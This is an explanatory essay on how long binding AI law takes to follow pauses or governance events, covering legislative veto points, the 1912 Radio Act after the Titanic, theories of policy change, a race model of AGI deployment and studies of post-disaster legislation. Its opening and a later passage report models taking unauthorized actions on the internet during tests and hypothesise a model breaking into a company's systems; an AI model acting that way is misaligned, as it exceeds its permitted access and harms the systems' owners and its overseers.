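# When Binding AI Law Follows a Pause or a Major Governance Event

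## Binding law, pauses and how the delay is measured

Binding AI law means the rules on artificial intelligence that a state can enforce with penalties, plus any treaty in force for the states that joined it. Most of the binding law that applies to developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) is only a few years old. Governments wrote much of the law on older technologies after a governance event, meaning an incident, disclosure, summit, accord or election that puts the rules for a technology on the political agenda. Sometimes a pause came first. A pause is a temporary halt to an activity, either voluntary or ordered by a government.

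How long after a pause or a major governance event does a developer acquire a new legal duty, and what determines whether it ever does? These questions became practical in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each suspended some training after their models took unauthorized actions on the internet during tests (Nolan, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

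### What can compel a developer

Whether a rule is binding depends on what happens to a company that refuses to follow it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes several Chinese instruments that cover similar ground but differ greatly in legal force. The Interim Measures of August 2023 require providers of public-facing generative models that could sway or mobilize public opinion to register them and pass a security assessment before release, and a regulator can delay a launch under these rules. The AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024 is non-binding guidance. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies voluntarily committed to assess their models before release, but this commitment doesn't let a regulator delay a launch.

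Some voluntary instruments are based on binding law. A company can legally decline to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but the duties behind the Code come from the AI Act, the EU's main AI statute. A developer of the largest models that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with those duties.

A US president uses an executive order to direct federal agencies, within powers that the Constitution or a statute already provides, and a successor can revoke it. An order can therefore change what agencies do to companies, but it cannot create a new offense. It also can do little about state laws. Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A presidential order of December 2025 targeted such laws, but as Zhang and colleagues note,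 preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law) generally requires an act of Congress.

Agencies can bind companies quickly if an existing statute covers the conduct. China's Interim Measures came from a regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, without a new AI statute. Britain also relied on existing regulators, but according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), ministers told them to apply a light touch to the uses of AI and left the development of frontier models alone. The government that took office in 2024 promised to close that gap but had not done so when the paper was written. Binding law here includes a regulator's enforceable rules but not a minister's promise of a bill.

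### Voluntary, ordered and partial pauses

A voluntary pause creates no duty, and whoever chose it can end it. In late November 2026, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the decision did not follow a security incident. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad-hoc decisions to slow down."

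A government needs a legal power to order a halt, usually one established in advance. In the Radio Act of 1912, for example, U.S. Congress (1912) made it a condition of every radio licence that the president could close the station "in time of war or public peril or disaster", with compensation for the owner. Because an ordered pause of this kind already rests on binding law, the open question is whether lasting rules follow it.

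Pauses can also be partial, and then their length depends on what one counts. OpenAI's halt in August 2026 covered reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its newest models intended for release. Liu reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026) that after two weeks some of that work had resumed and smaller runs went ahead, while the largest planned run stayed on hold. The two-week figure therefore describes only part of the halt.

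### Six dates on one clock

Comparisons between cases go wrong when one person counts to the signing of a law and another to the first fine. The same six dates serve for every case:

1. The event, which is the day of the accident, disclosure or political decision, or the day a pause began. A pause that follows an accident has two possible starting points.
2. The introduction of the bill, or for a treaty the opening of negotiations.
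3. Enactment, the moment a national law gets its final adoption, by signature or the equivalent. For a treaty the nearest counterpart is signature, which is weaker.
4. Entry into force, when the law or treaty legally exists as binding.
5. The application date, from which those covered must comply. One law can have several.
6. First enforcement, when an authority first penalizes someone or orders them to comply.

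Bills often sit in a legislature for years before an event prompts lawmakers to act on them. In those cases, counting from the event makes the drafting look much faster than it was. The gap between a law's enactment and its application can lengthen while an agency writes delegated rules, the detailed requirements that the statute leaves to it.

### Where a law can stop

A veto point is a stage or office that can stop a bill from becoming law. A US federal bill must pass many of them, and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes them in order. After a member introduces a bill, it goes to a committee, whose chair decides whether the committee will act on it. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue. If the committee votes to report the bill, majority leaders in the House of Representatives decide whether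 to schedule it. The House can then pass it by a simple majority under a rule written for that bill, or by a two-thirds vote under a faster procedure.

Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where a simple majority cannot end debate on most bills. Opponents can therefore block a vote by prolonging debate or threatening to, a tactic called the filibuster. To end a filibuster, sixteen senators must sign a motion, the Senate must wait two days of session, and three-fifths of its members, normally 60, must vote for the motion. Up to 30 hours of further consideration follow before the final vote, which needs only a majority. Both chambers must approve identical text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which it rarely does. A bill that is not enacted by the end of the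 two-year Congress in which it was introduced lapses, and its sponsors must start again.

The formal steps take little time in themselves. The House's faster procedure allows 40 minutes of debate, and the Senate can take up a bill at once if no senator objects. Most of the delay comes from disagreement and competition for floor time, so the formal steps are more useful for predicting whether a law will pass than when it will.

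As of December 2026, either a Senate filibuster or a presidential veto could block a US federal AI statute. Democrats won the Senate in November but will be four votes short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, and Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, reports that their leader, Chuck Schumer, has not committed to abolishing the filibuster. Donald Trump holds the veto until January 2029. Budget bills can pass the Senate without 60 votes, but strict limits keep them to spending and taxes, so they are poorly suited to imposing safety duties. Until 2029, a federal AI statute will need either Trump's consent or two-thirds of both chambers, and probably some Republican votes in the Senate as well.

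An EU regulation, which applies directly in every member state, starts with a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The European Parliament and the Council, made up of member states' ministers, must both approve it, and they do most of their bargaining with the Commission in closed negotiations called trilogues. In the 2019 to 2024 parliamentary term, the two bodies settled 86% of proposals at first reading and the other 14% early in the second, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025). Files settled at first reading took 17 months on average and those settled at second reading took 39 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024), which gives an overall average of about 20 months. This average covers only completed procedures, so stalled proposals do not lengthen it, and it excludes the time the Commission spent preparing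 its drafts.

Once adopted, a law is published and typically takes effect only after a further wait. One EU regulation in the handbook of the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, entered into force on the twentieth day after publication, as is usual, but three of its articles applied only six months after that.

Treaties take the longest route to becoming binding, because each government involved can be blocked at home. After negotiators agree a text, states sign it to signal that they intend to join, but signing ordinarily doesn't bind them to the treaty's main duties. Each state must then ratify the treaty to formally consent to be bound, which in the United States requires the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. A treaty may still not take effect until enough other states have joined. The 1974 version of the *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS Convention)*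 entered into force twelve months after at least 25 states, with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage between them, had joined. Such a threshold lets countries with large fleets collectively block a treaty long after it is signed. Some treaties also need a national statute before anyone within a country has to obey them.

### The Titanic on the clock

The liner *Titanic* sank on April 15, 1912, killing more than 1,500 people. On August 13, 120 days later, President William Howard Taft signed the Radio Act, which required radio operators in the United States to obtain a federal licence. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *August 1912*, a US government page, gives the usual account that the disaster prompted the law.

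Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, rejects that account. By his account, a Senate subcommittee had finished its work and the bill had left committee before the ship sank, and the disaster ensured that it passed. Howeth's version is more convincing because he follows the legislation through its hearings, and there is other evidence that the process was well under way. The website United States Early Radio History traces the act to a bill of December 11, 1911, 126 days before the sinking. It is uncertain which bill to count from. The website cites a House bill by a member named Alexander, Howeth cites Senate bill 5334, and the printed statute carries the number S. 6412. Committees can replace the bill they received with a clean draft, so the date of introduction is often the least certain date in measuring the delay.

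The bill was ready because the United States needed a statute to carry out a radio treaty that the Senate had earlier failed to approve. The country had helped write the treaty, the Berlin Convention, in 1906, but companies that opposed regulation helped keep the Senate from approving it in 1908. Elections in 1910 weakened those companies' allies in Congress. Then the treaty's members withdrew America's invitation to the next radio conference, due in London in June 1912, and a Senate committee hastily took the treaty up again that February. The Senate approved it in April, more than five years after it was written. The Radio Act took nearly six years if the delay is measured from the Berlin Convention.

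A second statute, which Taft had signed three weeks earlier, on July 23, addressed the failures at sea more directly. Ships near the *Titanic* had missed its distress calls because they had no radio or only one operator, who had to sleep. The law required two skilled operators and backup power. Work on this law too had begun before the sinking, when members of Congress were studying it as an amendment to the Radio Ship Act of 1910. William Jennings Bryan, a politician with much influence in Congress, had pushed for it after he was rescued from a stranded steamer in November 1911.

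The 1910 act followed a different event and took longer. The liner *Republic* sank after a collision in January 1909. Thanks to radio, rescuers saved about 1,650 people from the two ships, and six died. Three bills were before Congress within two weeks, and by February 18 a House committee had reported one favorably, but that Congress expired on March 3 without enacting it. The next Congress passed a similar bill in June 1910, 17 months after the collision, and the act took effect in July 1911.

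Neither of the 1912 laws took effect as soon as it was signed. The Radio Act came into force four months later, on December 13. After that, an unlicensed operator risked a fine of up to $500 and the loss of the apparatus. Four months was probably enough because Congress had written nineteen technical regulations into the act instead of leaving them all to an agency. The ship-radio law took effect in stages. The compilation *Radio Laws of the U S 1931* (1931) lists April 1, 1913 for the Great Lakes and July 1, 1913 for ocean cargo steamers.

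The international response took longer still. Thirteen countries met in London in November 1913 and signed the first Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) on January 20, 1914. It provided for an ice patrol in the North Atlantic, lifeboat places for everyone on board and continuous radio watches on the larger classes of ship. Then the First World War broke out. According to The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)*, only five of the thirteen countries ratified it: Britain, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. Britain ratified on December 30, 1914, with a note reserving the right to delay enforcing certain provisions until the fighting ended.

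Records conflict on whether the convention ever entered into force. The treaty database entry in UK Parliament's *Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* says it did on July 1, 1915. *The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*, from the trade publication Ships and Ports, states that the war prevented it from entering into force that month, though Britain, France, the United States and the Scandinavian countries drew on it for national rules. The database date is most likely the planned one. The same entry has Romania ratifying in 1905, nine years before the convention existed, so it is not fully reliable. Even if the convention did take effect in 1915, eight of the thirteen countries stayed outside it and the leading member had reserved the right to delay enforcement. A replacement negotiated in 1929 entered into force in 1933, 21 years after the sinking.

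Counted in days from April 15, 1912, the three instruments compare as follows.

| Stage | Ship-radio law | Radio Act | First SOLAS convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill introduced or talks opened | Under study before the sinking | December 11, 1911 (126 days before) | November 1913 (about 19 months after) |
| Enactment or signature | July 23, 1912 (99) | August 13, 1912 (120) | January 20, 1914 (645) |
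| Entry into force or application | April 1, 1913 on the Great Lakes (351); July 1, 1913 for ocean cargo steamers (442) | December 13, 1912 (242) | Planned for July 1, 1915 (1,172); overtaken by the war |

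## What theories of policy change predict

The Radio Act of 1912 passed within months of the *Titanic*'s sinking, after years of delay. Political scientists have several explanations for why governments neglect a problem and then act quickly. These explanations differ on how much a disaster contributes, and therefore on how soon they predict a law will follow one.

### Ready-made proposals and short windows

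John Kingdon developed the best-known explanation of policy change by interviewing people who worked on US health and transport policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three streams that run largely independently. In the problem stream, people notice that something is wrong because an indicator such as the crime rate has worsened or a sudden event has occurred. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often long before anyone in power asks for one. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration and shifts in the national mood. Major change becomes possible when the streams meet in a policy window, a short period when a problem has attention, a workable proposal exists and politicians are willing to adopt it.

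Most policy windows close before anyone uses them, according to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016). Attention tends to shift before officials can work through the options from scratch, and Cairney (2017) argues in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that it is too late to start developing a solution once people are paying attention to the problem. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* lists Kingdon's reasons for a window closing: the problem seems fixed, people decide the effort is going nowhere, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or no single proposal wins out. A voluntary pause could therefore delay a law if it persuades people that developers have dealt with the problem themselves.

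Kingdon's theory predicts that a law will either pass soon after an event or wait for another policy window, and that its main provisions will have been proposed before the event. The Radio Act of 1912 fits well. Laws that lawmakers devised entirely after a disaster and passed while attention was still high would be evidence against the theory.

Testing this can be circular, because once a law has passed, it is easy to say that the streams must have met. Howlett, McConnell and Perl warn in *Kingdon à la Carte* that mistaking a metaphor for a model makes it harder to develop testable theories. A fair test has to establish, without looking at the outcome, whether a draft and a willing majority existed.

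### Why some disasters teach nothing

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for crises and disasters, but also for symbols that suddenly catch on and for policymakers' personal experiences. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, limits the term to crises and disasters. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare and harmful, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time, so those who would prefer to keep the problem quiet have no time to act before the public finds out.

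Birkland has argued that an event's effects show within two years, though they fade much sooner for some events and last much longer for others. He also stresses that an event may change nothing. It can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but it doesn't create a policy on its own.

Birkland's earlier work suggested that disasters prompt people to learn about the underlying problem. He now considers that account incomplete, because a large disaster soon becomes a symbol that each side interprets to suit its aims. Supporters of a measure present the disaster as proof that existing policy failed and that their measure would have prevented the disaster. Opponents try to delay action until the alarm subsides and people start to consider the costs. National governments drew different conclusions from the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident.

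An AI incident may leave even more room for this kind of argument. If a model breaks into a company's systems during a test, one person can blame the model, another the engineers who configured the test, and a third the company's weak security. Each diagnosis supports a different law, or no law at all.

Birkland's theory would be hard to defend if lawmakers paid no more attention to a problem after large disasters than after small ones. It is much harder to refute with a single case, because he concedes that nobody can tell how focal an event was until its effects appear. A disaster that led to no law can therefore always be reclassified as one that never focused attention.

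### How long attention lasts

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described how public concern fades. Experts worry about a problem that the public ignores. A dramatic event then alarms people, who at first are confident that society can solve the problem quickly. Gradually they realize that a solution would cost a great deal and would take benefits away from some people, often millions. Some get discouraged, some feel threatened and others get bored, and by then a newer issue is competing for their attention. Concern settles below its peak but usually above its level before the alarm. Agencies and programs created in the meantime almost always survive.

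Downs did not say how long these stages last, so his theory predicts no deadline for legislation. It predicts only that a law is most likely before the public realizes what solving the problem would require. If laws were as likely in the fourth year after an event as in the first, that would be evidence against the theory.

He also thought that only some problems go through the cycle. These problems harm a minority of people, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting in themselves. AI meets the second condition because it benefits powerful groups, but it does not meet the third. New models and incidents keep returning it to the news, so concern about AI may fade more slowly than concern about smog did.

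Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, noted that Downs never made clear whether government acts before or after the public realizes the costs. This matters because an agency that already exists doesn't close when people lose interest. They tested the cycle against 2,071 cases in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization between 1933 and 1982. In almost every policy area, this activity had a clear peak decade, which coincided with the peak of public concern or came just after it. In the five areas where they could make the comparison, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it.

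This supports Downs's claim that a burst of concern leaves something lasting behind. But Peters and Hogwood counted by decade, which is too coarse to show whether a government took six months or six years to respond. They also counted organizations rather than laws, though in the United States creating an organization often requires a law.

### Long stability and sudden change

Kingdon's framework explains sudden change better than it explains long periods of stability. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) lists stability among the framework's limitations and turns to Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium, which covers both stability and sudden change.

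Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) explain in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* that a government can't discuss everything at once, so it leaves most issues to small communities of specialists. These communities deal with thousands of issues in parallel and make modest adjustments. Baumgartner and Jones call a community dominated by a single interest a policy monopoly. A favorable public image protects it. Civilian nuclear power in the United States, for example, was associated with economic progress and technical expertise until opponents associated it with danger.

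Once an issue's image changes, outsiders feel entitled to intervene and the issue moves up to Congress and the president, who can handle only a few major issues at a time. Attention then attracts more attention. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Afterwards, coverage, concern and hearings stopped moving together, and crime policy went back to the specialists.

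This theory predicts that change will be fast once it begins, but it is little help in predicting when it will begin. Baumgartner and colleagues compare policy to a pile of sand, where one more grain may do nothing or may cause a landslide. A huge disaster can set off a major change, and so can a minor event after years of accumulated pressure. An issue must also reach the national agenda before major change can happen, and even then opponents often weaken reforms at the decision stage.

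The theory predicts that yearly changes in government spending will not follow the bell curve expected if governments adjusted smoothly to circumstances. Baumgartner and colleagues examined 60 categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003 and found far more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more very large ones than a bell curve contains. They write that they would have to question the theory's application to budgeting if very large changes were missing at some levels of government or in some periods. The budget data are good evidence that policy moves in bursts, but they are much less informative about whether accidents start the bursts, which matters more for predicting an AI law.

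Baumgartner and Jones also point out that a campaign can pursue a policy in more than one place. A proposal that fails in Congress may succeed in a state, as frontier AI rules did in California. State laws can have lasting effects. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that early design choices shape later policy, citing the history of the internet.

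### Who can refuse

In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis focuses on the people or bodies whose agreement a policy change requires, such as a president, a legislative chamber or a coalition party. Change gets harder as the number of these veto players grows and as their preferences move further apart. The internal unity of collective bodies also matters.

Suppose the strictness of AI law runs from 0 to 10 and current law is at 2. The legislature's ideal is 6 and the president's is 3, and each prefers whichever law is closer to its ideal. The president will accept anything between 2 and 4, because any law above 4 is further from 3 than current law is. The legislature would accept much stricter laws, but nothing above 4 can pass.

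If a disaster moves the legislature's ideal from 6 to 9, the limit stays at 4. If it instead moves the president's ideal from 3 to 5, the limit rises to 8. Adding a second chamber whose ideal is 4 makes no difference, since it accepts everything that the original president does. But a chamber with an ideal of 1 would block any tightening.

Under veto player theory, the size of a disaster matters much less than whether it changes the most reluctant veto player's mind. In the United States in late 2026, that means the president or the senators needed to reach 60 votes. The theory mainly addresses how far a law can move, and only indirectly when. It would be weakened if divided governments had passed major laws as often as united ones. A companion essay by Jones, Larsen-Price and Wilkerson in Baumgartner and colleagues' collection offers some support for the general idea. They compared what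 Americans told Gallup was the country's most important problem with several kinds of government output, and found that the amount of institutional friction accounted for most of the pattern in those outputs.

### The race model

These theories are about governments. Developers might also slow down by themselves after a warning shot, an AI incident serious enough to reveal a danger but small enough to recover from. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they would not. Tan's model, which first appeared in December 2025, has two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. Whoever deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Five quantities determine what each receives:

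- V is the economic value of the AGI system.
- π is the probability that the system is safe. It rises with time spent on safety research, but at a diminishing rate.
- D is the cost of a catastrophe to each player.
- I is what the leader spends to deploy.
- S is the share of the value that goes to the follower.

The leader's expected payoff is

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the follower's is

F = SπV − (1 − π)D.

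The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, because an AGI disaster would hit the follower just as hard as the leader. To find the point at which a player is indifferent between leading and following, Tan sets L equal to F. The catastrophe terms cancel, which leaves

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Above this value, which does not depend on D, each player would rather lead than follow. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that holds back can expect to survive. There, the cost of war arises only if someone attacks, so a more destructive war makes attacking less attractive.

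For illustration, let S be 0, π be 0.8, I be 10 and D be 100. Players prefer leading to following once the system is worth 12.5, but the leader's expected payoff stays negative until it is worth 37.5. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region". If the system is worth 20, the leader can expect to lose 14 and the follower 20, so leading is still better. Raising D to 1,000 moves the upper boundary to 262.5 but leaves the lower one at 12.5, so a worse possible catastrophe widens the region without deterring anyone from leading.

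A warning shot can speed up the race if each player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. The advantage of leading then includes what Tan calls the saviour premium, which is the damage from a catastrophe (D) multiplied by the difference between the two safety probabilities. If a developer puts its own chance of safety at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.75, the threshold for deploying falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If an incident then persuades the developer that D is 200 instead of 100, the threshold falls to zero.

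This result depends on what people learn from the incident. Tan treats a warning shot as news about D, the harm a catastrophe would do. A real incident would often also lower estimates of π by revealing that systems are less safe than their developers thought. In the original example, if both players cut their estimate of π from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold doubles to 25, and a player with a system worth 20 would now rather wait.

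On Tan's formulas, a warning shot can slow a race or accelerate it, depending partly on whose system failed. If a developer lowers its estimate of its own safety to 0.6 and still puts its rival's at 0.8, its threshold for deploying rises to 50. If it lowers only its estimate of the rival's safety, it has reason to deploy at any value.

### Why outside liability changes the result

Tan's main remedy is a cost that falls only on the leader. If a regulator makes whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for an extra amount, that amount appears in L but not in F, so it doesn't cancel. In the example, a liability of 100 raises the threshold from 12.5 to 37.5. A liability of 200, twice D, raises it to 62.5, the value at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two players together.

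Tan proposes that developers deposit money before they deploy, because nobody could collect twice the cost of a global catastrophe after it happened. A developer that launches without an independent safety certificate would lose the deposit, even if nothing goes wrong. Tan admits that nobody could deposit that much either, but argues that smaller deposits would still help.

The deposit might not have to be as large as 200. Under Tan's formula, the developer loses it only if the system turns out to be unsafe, which happens one time in five in the example. If the developer were certain to lose the deposit for launching without certification, a deposit of 40 would have the same effect.

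Sharing the prize has the same effect. If the follower is sure of 40% of the value, the threshold in the example is again 62.5, and with an equal split, going first no longer has any advantage. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything. So far AI has not worked that way. Bommasani and colleagues name models from eight companies as examples of the frontier in March 2025. Tan's claim is about AGI, which Tan expects to give the first mover lasting dominance, and evidence from today's market can't settle whether that is right. But the model's result weakens steadily as S rises, so the model is a poor basis for saying that warning shots will fail in general.

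Tan also assumes that a player who waits will be overtaken. If both held back, each would get zero, which is much better than losing 14 or 20. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, found that mutual restraint can be stable when the expected cost of misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race starts, and that once a race is under way, each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. The disagreement is therefore about what each side expects the other to do, which an enforceable rule could change.

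The model's most important omission is government, since in the basic version no legislature responds to the warning shot. Tan grants that an incident would matter if it led regulators to impose liability or prize-sharing, but whether it would is the question theories of policy change are meant to answer. The model is more convincing as an argument that voluntary restraint is unreliable than as a forecast that law will not follow.

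It also matters whether the players are states or companies. Tan describes them as sovereign states, mainly the United States and China, but several of the examples are companies. A national legislature can impose the same deposit on every company in its jurisdiction. No equivalent body has authority over two states, so they would need a treaty and a way to check compliance. Tan finds that monitoring helps while both sides know that AGI is far off, but can backfire when AGI is close, because a country that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

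The record on treaties gives little reason to expect binding global rules on AI quickly. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, finds that nearly all global rules on AI remain non-binding, and argues that major change in international institutions requires a crisis. His examples are the League of Nations, the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments created all three, so these examples can't show how often a crisis leads to no new institution. He also observes that in talks on autonomous weapons, the countries most able to deploy them have tended to be the least willing to accept even non-binding commitments.

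### Conditions to test

Together, the theories and the race model suggest seven conditions that could make binding law more likely or faster.

1. The event does visible harm, and most people agree on its cause. Laws that followed a near miss, or a disaster whose cause stayed in dispute, would count against this.
2. Someone has already drafted the law. The US drug laws of 1938 and 1962, for example, both grew out of bills that were before Congress when a drug disaster struck.
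3. There are few veto points, or the people who control them want similar things. The position of the most reluctant one should predict the outcome better than the number of deaths does.
4. The industry accepts the law, or at least stops fighting it. Chesterman notes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory and oppose specific proposals in practice, so the test is what they say about the actual bill. Baumgartner and Jones give some reason to doubt this condition, since outsiders can overwhelm an established interest once an issue reaches the national agenda.
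5. An agency has the staff, expertise and legal powers to enforce the law. This should affect the time from enactment to first enforcement more than the time from the event to enactment.
6. The legislature has enough time left to act. The ship-radio bill of 1909, for example, lapsed when its Congress ended.
7. For a treaty, the leading powers agree on its terms and can verify that the others comply. An effective treaty that entered into force without the countries most advanced in the technology would count against this.

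## Statistical studies and forecasts

Testing these conditions requires counting many events, including those that led to no law. Almost no one has done this for technology laws. The best evidence on how legislatures respond to shocks comes from studies of US gun policy, environmental votes in Congress and natural disasters.

### More bills, but not always more laws

After a mass shooting, US state legislators propose more gun bills, but what they enact depends on who controls the legislature. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) covers more than 20,000 bills and about 3,200 enacted laws from all 50 states between 1989 and 2014. It compares changes in gun legislation in states that had just had a mass shooting with changes over the same period in states that had not. One shooting raised the number of gun bills introduced in that state over the next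 year by 15%, and by more if the press covered it heavily.

Enacted laws followed a different pattern. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions doubled in the year after a shooting, while the number tightening them did not change significantly. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on enacted laws where Democrats were in control.

Nobody can predict which state will have a mass shooting in which year, so it is fairly safe to read these results as cause and effect. But the method misses any response that all states share. If a shooting in Connecticut prompts legislators across the country to act, a comparison between states cancels out that effect.

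The parties are less clearly divided over AI than over guns, so the loosening seen in gun law may not occur in AI law. AI law probably will have a similar gap between bills introduced and laws passed, so a count of new AI bills after an incident is weak evidence that a law is coming. An incident could also help pass a law that reduces developers' duties, such as one that preempts state rules.

### Why disasters can lose votes

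Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, asked whether disasters make individual members of Congress more willing to regulate. He used 380 environmental votes in the House of Representatives between 1973 and 2002 that the League of Conservation Voters, an advocacy group, had chosen as important. Fifteen came soon after one of five disasters: the toxic waste at Love Canal in New York, the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the gas leak at Bhopal in India and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Kahn compared each member's votes on those fifteen with the same member's other environmental votes that year.

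On average, members were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmental side on the disaster votes. They were also 2.1 points more likely to miss those votes, compared with a normal absence rate of 9.8%.

Kahn attributes the drop in support after a disaster to environmentalists asking for more. The sponsors of post-disaster measures had taken the environmental side in 73% of their own votes, compared with 57% for the sponsors of ordinary measures. In the votes up to 1998, for which he knew the sponsors, support dropped by 3.3 points. When he controlled for the sponsor's record, the drop shrank to 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from chance. His explanation fits these results well, though a sponsor's record is only a rough guide to how strict a bill is.

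Support also varied widely around the average. It was 15 points higher than usual on the Love Canal votes and 27 points lower on the Chernobyl ones. Members who took no corporate campaign money were 5.7 points more likely to take the environmental side after a disaster, and each ten-point increase in the corporate share of a member's campaign money went with a figure 7.5 points lower. Companies may give to members who already agree with them, so this doesn't show that money changed votes. In *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), a summary of the study, Kahn said, "Environmental disasters polarize the Congress; they're not uniting Congress."

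Kahn's result concerns how far a law goes, and it suggests that a disaster can help secure a law while reducing some of the support for its strictest provisions. It doesn't show that disasters prevent laws, because the League usually leaves out votes on which nearly everyone agrees, including some of the most important ones. The fifteen votes omit, for example, the House's 375 to 5 passage of its oil liability bill after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Even so, the environmental side won eight of the fifteen, including the 212 to 211 vote that created a public register of toxic emissions a year after Bhopal.

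In one of the seven defeats, the House voted 254 to 135 against an amendment for a six-month moratorium on construction permits for new nuclear plants. The vote came in November 1979, eight months after Three Mile Island. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already stopped issuing those permits on its own, so the amendment was partly symbolic.

*Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability* uses federal disaster declarations from 1989 to 2014 and finds that members of Congress were more likely to support environmental regulation in the year after a hurricane hit their district. The change lasted, and it lost them votes at the next election. It came mainly from members who were experienced, held safe seats or had strong environmental records. Kahn, whom the study seems to contradict, also found the largest increases among liberal members from the Northeast. Both results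 are consistent with disasters mobilizing people who were already sympathetic, which does little to win over the most reluctant veto player.

Outside the United States, the evidence that disasters improve policy is weaker still. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) followed 85 countries for eight years. Neither the number of natural disasters nor their severity, measured by deaths, people affected and economic losses, was generally associated with better policy for reducing disaster risk. A major strength of the study is that it includes the many disasters that did not change policy. Natural disasters are an imperfect guide to AI, though, because no one creates them and there is no company to regulate afterwards.

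### AI rules and favorable news

AI rules multiplied after 2022 without a disaster on the scale of Bhopal. An analysis of 2015 to 2025 combined worldwide news data from the GDELT database, Google search trends and a hand-compiled list of regulatory events. AI regulatory events rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 1.00 a month afterwards. The increase coincided with the most favorable sustained news coverage of AI in the period and the largest rise in searches about it.

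This is evidence against the view that governments regulate technology only when the news about it is frightening. It is weaker evidence against the view that fear matters, because average tone can be favorable while a minority of articles, or a few private briefings, alarm the officials who write the rules. Coverage also varied by region. GDELT Project's *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* describes a study of 141,509 articles from the two years after ChatGPT's launch. The study found cautious optimism overall, but a warmer tone in South and East Asia and more regulatory skepticism in Western media. A worldwide average may therefore be a poor measure of what legislators in Brussels or Washington were reading.

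The analysis offers some support for a more modest conclusion, that prominence can put a technology on the agenda whether people are excited or afraid. Once the analysis accounted for how much people searched for AI, the volume of news coverage did not improve its predictions of regulation.

The design can't show causation, however, because the tests only measure whether one series helps predict later values of another. A third factor, such as rapid progress in AI, could increase searches, news and rules together. The tests were inconclusive on the main question of whether public attention predicts regulation at all. The rates work out to only about 14 events before ChatGPT and 37 after it, and the list includes regulatory events of any kind, so the increase is not a sevenfold rise in binding law. The data also have just one turning point and no comparison group of countries that ChatGPT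 did not reach. Some of the later rules were in progress before ChatGPT launched. The European Commission, for example, had proposed the AI Act 19 months earlier, in April 2021.

### How long treaties take

The data on timing is better for treaties. *Environmental ratification moves* (Mazzega, 2024) gives dates for 51 environmental treaties adopted between 1958 and 2018. For the 49 with a recorded delay, the median time from adoption to entry into force was 4.4 years, the average was 4.7 and the longest was 17.2. Countries that ratified took a median of 5.1 years, but this varied widely by treaty. The median was 328 days for the Paris Agreement on climate change and more than 13 years (4,812 days) for a convention on the use of international rivers.

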